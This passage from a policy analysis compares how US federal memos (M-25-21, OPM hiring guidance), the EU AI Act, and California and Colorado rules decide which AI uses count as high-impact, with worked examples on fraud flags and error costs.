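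An agency's inventory can miss important uses even when every field is complete. The inspector general of Veterans Affairs (VA), the department's internal watchdog, examined two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department had not identified them as high-impact. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that clinicians were using them to document patient care. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared, 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting clinical notes, according to TechTarget. The prompts show that clinical use occurred, but not how common it was, because they were not a random sample.

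GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

### Later guidance on human review

OMB does not seem to have changed the M-25-21 test since 2025. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added separate requirements for contracts to buy language models. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gave its own interpretation of the test but acknowledged that M-25-21 takes precedence.

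OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) treats AI that screens or summarises job applications as generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and bases the decision on that review. Under this test, which OPM calls "functional, not formal", the agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the output or repeat the AI's reasons without checking them.

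This distinction is sensible, and the independent official OPM describes would come close to providing meaningful review. But an agency cannot tell from written reasons alone whether its officials are independent. In the University of Washington experiment, people could read all five CVs and still followed a moderately biased AI almost exactly. Many could probably have justified their choices from the CVs. OPM expects agencies to check samples of the AI's output for accuracy, but it does not ask them to measure how strongly the AI influences officials. The rules require testing before deployment only for uses an agency has already classed as high-impact.

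Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed OPM's clear instructions. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he similarly objects that a tool can greatly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards. The same concern applies to ELITE, a Palantir tool that generates leads for Homeland Security. The department did not class it as high-impact, FedScoop reports, partly because it only produces addresses in a standard format, but those addresses can still determine whose homes officers visit.

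FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in force since September now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its own AI rules, including its prohibitions. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply to high-impact uses. Critics doubt that this requirement will restrain the department much, because the waivers get no independent review and do not expire.

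Staff shortages may matter as much as the rules. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, as saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas wants the department to give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously, which M-25-21 allows where suitable. But he was speaking as an IT and security manager, and limiting an agent's network access does not help an applicant whose benefit the agent wrongly stops.

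### The EU, California and Colorado

The EU's AI Act also has a list, Annex III, of high-risk uses in areas such as policing, migration, education, employment, credit and public benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the duties for high-risk systems if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

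The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 10 requires a provider's training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom deployers will use the system, and take account of the place and setting. These requirements are more specific than M-25-21's. For example, a vendor could not easily justify testing software for Dutch benefits only on Spanish claims. But the Act sets no sample size, so what counts as "sufficiently representative" will depend on technical standards and regulators.

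Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also ensure that the input data are representative, to the extent that it controls them. As in the United States, a person generally does not have to approve every output, but two people must normally confirm some biometric identifications.

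The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already limits solely automated decisions.

California's privacy regulator has made rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about finance, housing, education, work or health care. From January 2027, businesses must tell people before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually let them opt out. A business can often offer an appeal to a person instead of an opt-out. The rules do not apply if a person who understands the output also considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Under M-25-21, by contrast, having such a reviewer does not by itself exempt a system.

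Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences a *consequential decision*, one that seriously affects a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, health care or public benefits. After an adverse decision, the person can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. The legislature dropped the earlier law's duties to run a risk management programme and assess impacts.

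| | M-25-21 | EU AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal agencies | Public and private providers and deployers | Mainly larger businesses | Developers and businesses that use the technology |
| What triggers the duties | Output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects | Use is in Annex III and no exception applies | Technology replaces human judgement in a listed decision | Technology materially influences a listed decision |
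| Test data | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes | Must be sufficiently representative | No general duty | No general duty |
| Human role | Suitable oversight, and review or appeal when appropriate | Competent people who can override or stop the system | Opt-out or appeal to a person | Review after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable |
| AI that flags benefit fraud | Presumed high-impact | Probably high-risk | Not covered | Probably covered if it influences a refusal |
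| Main duties begin | April 2026 | December 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

System A from the housing example flags 590 of 10,000 claims, 495 of them wrongly. If a US federal agency froze payments on all 590, the flags would clearly be a principal basis for its action. The agency would have to test the system, assess its impact and give the 495 wrongly flagged people a way to appeal. If a caseworker read every file first, the agency might argue that her judgement was the real basis. But if she only looked for reasons to support the flag, that argument should fail under OPM's test.

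The EU's list includes public benefits, and System A profiles applicants, so the agency probably could not claim that the flags were only preparation for a caseworker. From December 2027, the vendor would have to use representative data and the agency would have to appoint competent overseers. Because the agency is a public body, it would also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

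California's rules would not cover the same system, because they don't apply to public agencies or to decisions about benefits. Colorado's list includes public benefits, but the law is mainly about those doing business in the state, so it applies more clearly to a private contractor than to a government office. An applicant could also ask for review only after an adverse decision. If the agency investigated her for two months and then paid in full, she might have no claim, even though this is the most common harm that System A causes.

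### Lists or measured risk

A list of subjects is only a rough guide to how much harm an AI tool's errors can cause. Suppose a federal agency uses one tool to decide 200 loan applications a year. It wrongly refuses two people, at a cost of $5,000 each, or $10,000 in total. Another tool sorts a million letters a year and sends 0.5% of them, or 5,000, to the wrong office. One in 50 of these is an appeal that misses its deadline, which costs the sender $1,000. These 100 missed appeals cost $100,000 in total.

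| One year | Loan tool | Letter sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors | 2 | 5,000 |
| People harmed | 2 | 100 |
| Total harm | $10,000 | $100,000 |

OMB's list includes the loan tool but probably not the letter sorter, which does ten times as much harm. An agency that judged each use by its measured risk would give the letters more attention. It could also stop reviewing a listed tool's output where reviewers added nothing, as the cost rule from breast screening suggests.

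But the agency must test both tools before comparing them this way, so it cannot use measured risk to choose which tools to test. It can use a list, because a list depends only on what a tool is for. Friedler and Selbst add that a list gives agencies a shared understanding of which systems are high-impact. Agencies differ in how well they can judge this themselves. The Federation of American Scientists warns that small or poorly funded agencies, including those whose tools most affect people on low incomes, may struggle to build the same safeguards as rich ones.

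Case-by-case judgement also leaves the decision to the agency that wants to use the tool. The inventories show that several agencies reclassified tools around the deadline, which is some reason to worry. Some of those decisions may have been correct, since a general office assistant at a laboratory may well affect nobody's rights. But when Homeland Security reclassifies a tool, deletes its account of the safeguards and gives no reason, outsiders cannot tell whether it is fixing a mistake or evading the rules.

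It therefore seems best to use a list to decide which tools an agency must test, and the test results to decide how much human review each tool needs. Most of System A's flags are wrong, so a caseworker should examine each flag before the agency stops a payment. If only 1% of a later version's flags were wrong, and no group fared much worse, the agency might reasonably consider lighter checks and a fast appeal. The list would need regular additions, because staff find new uses for general tools, as the VA's clinicians did.

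An agency that wants to take a tool off the list should also have to produce evidence. To show that a fraud score is not a principal basis for decisions, the housing agency could run the same test as the bank in the credit example, using randomly assigned scores, and publish the results. Friedler, who worked on the Biden memorandum, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That rule would cover the CV summaries that OPM generally exempts, but also many harmless search tools. Agencies could manage the extra work by keeping the tests for such tools short, since they are already expected to match their precautions to the risk under M-25-21.
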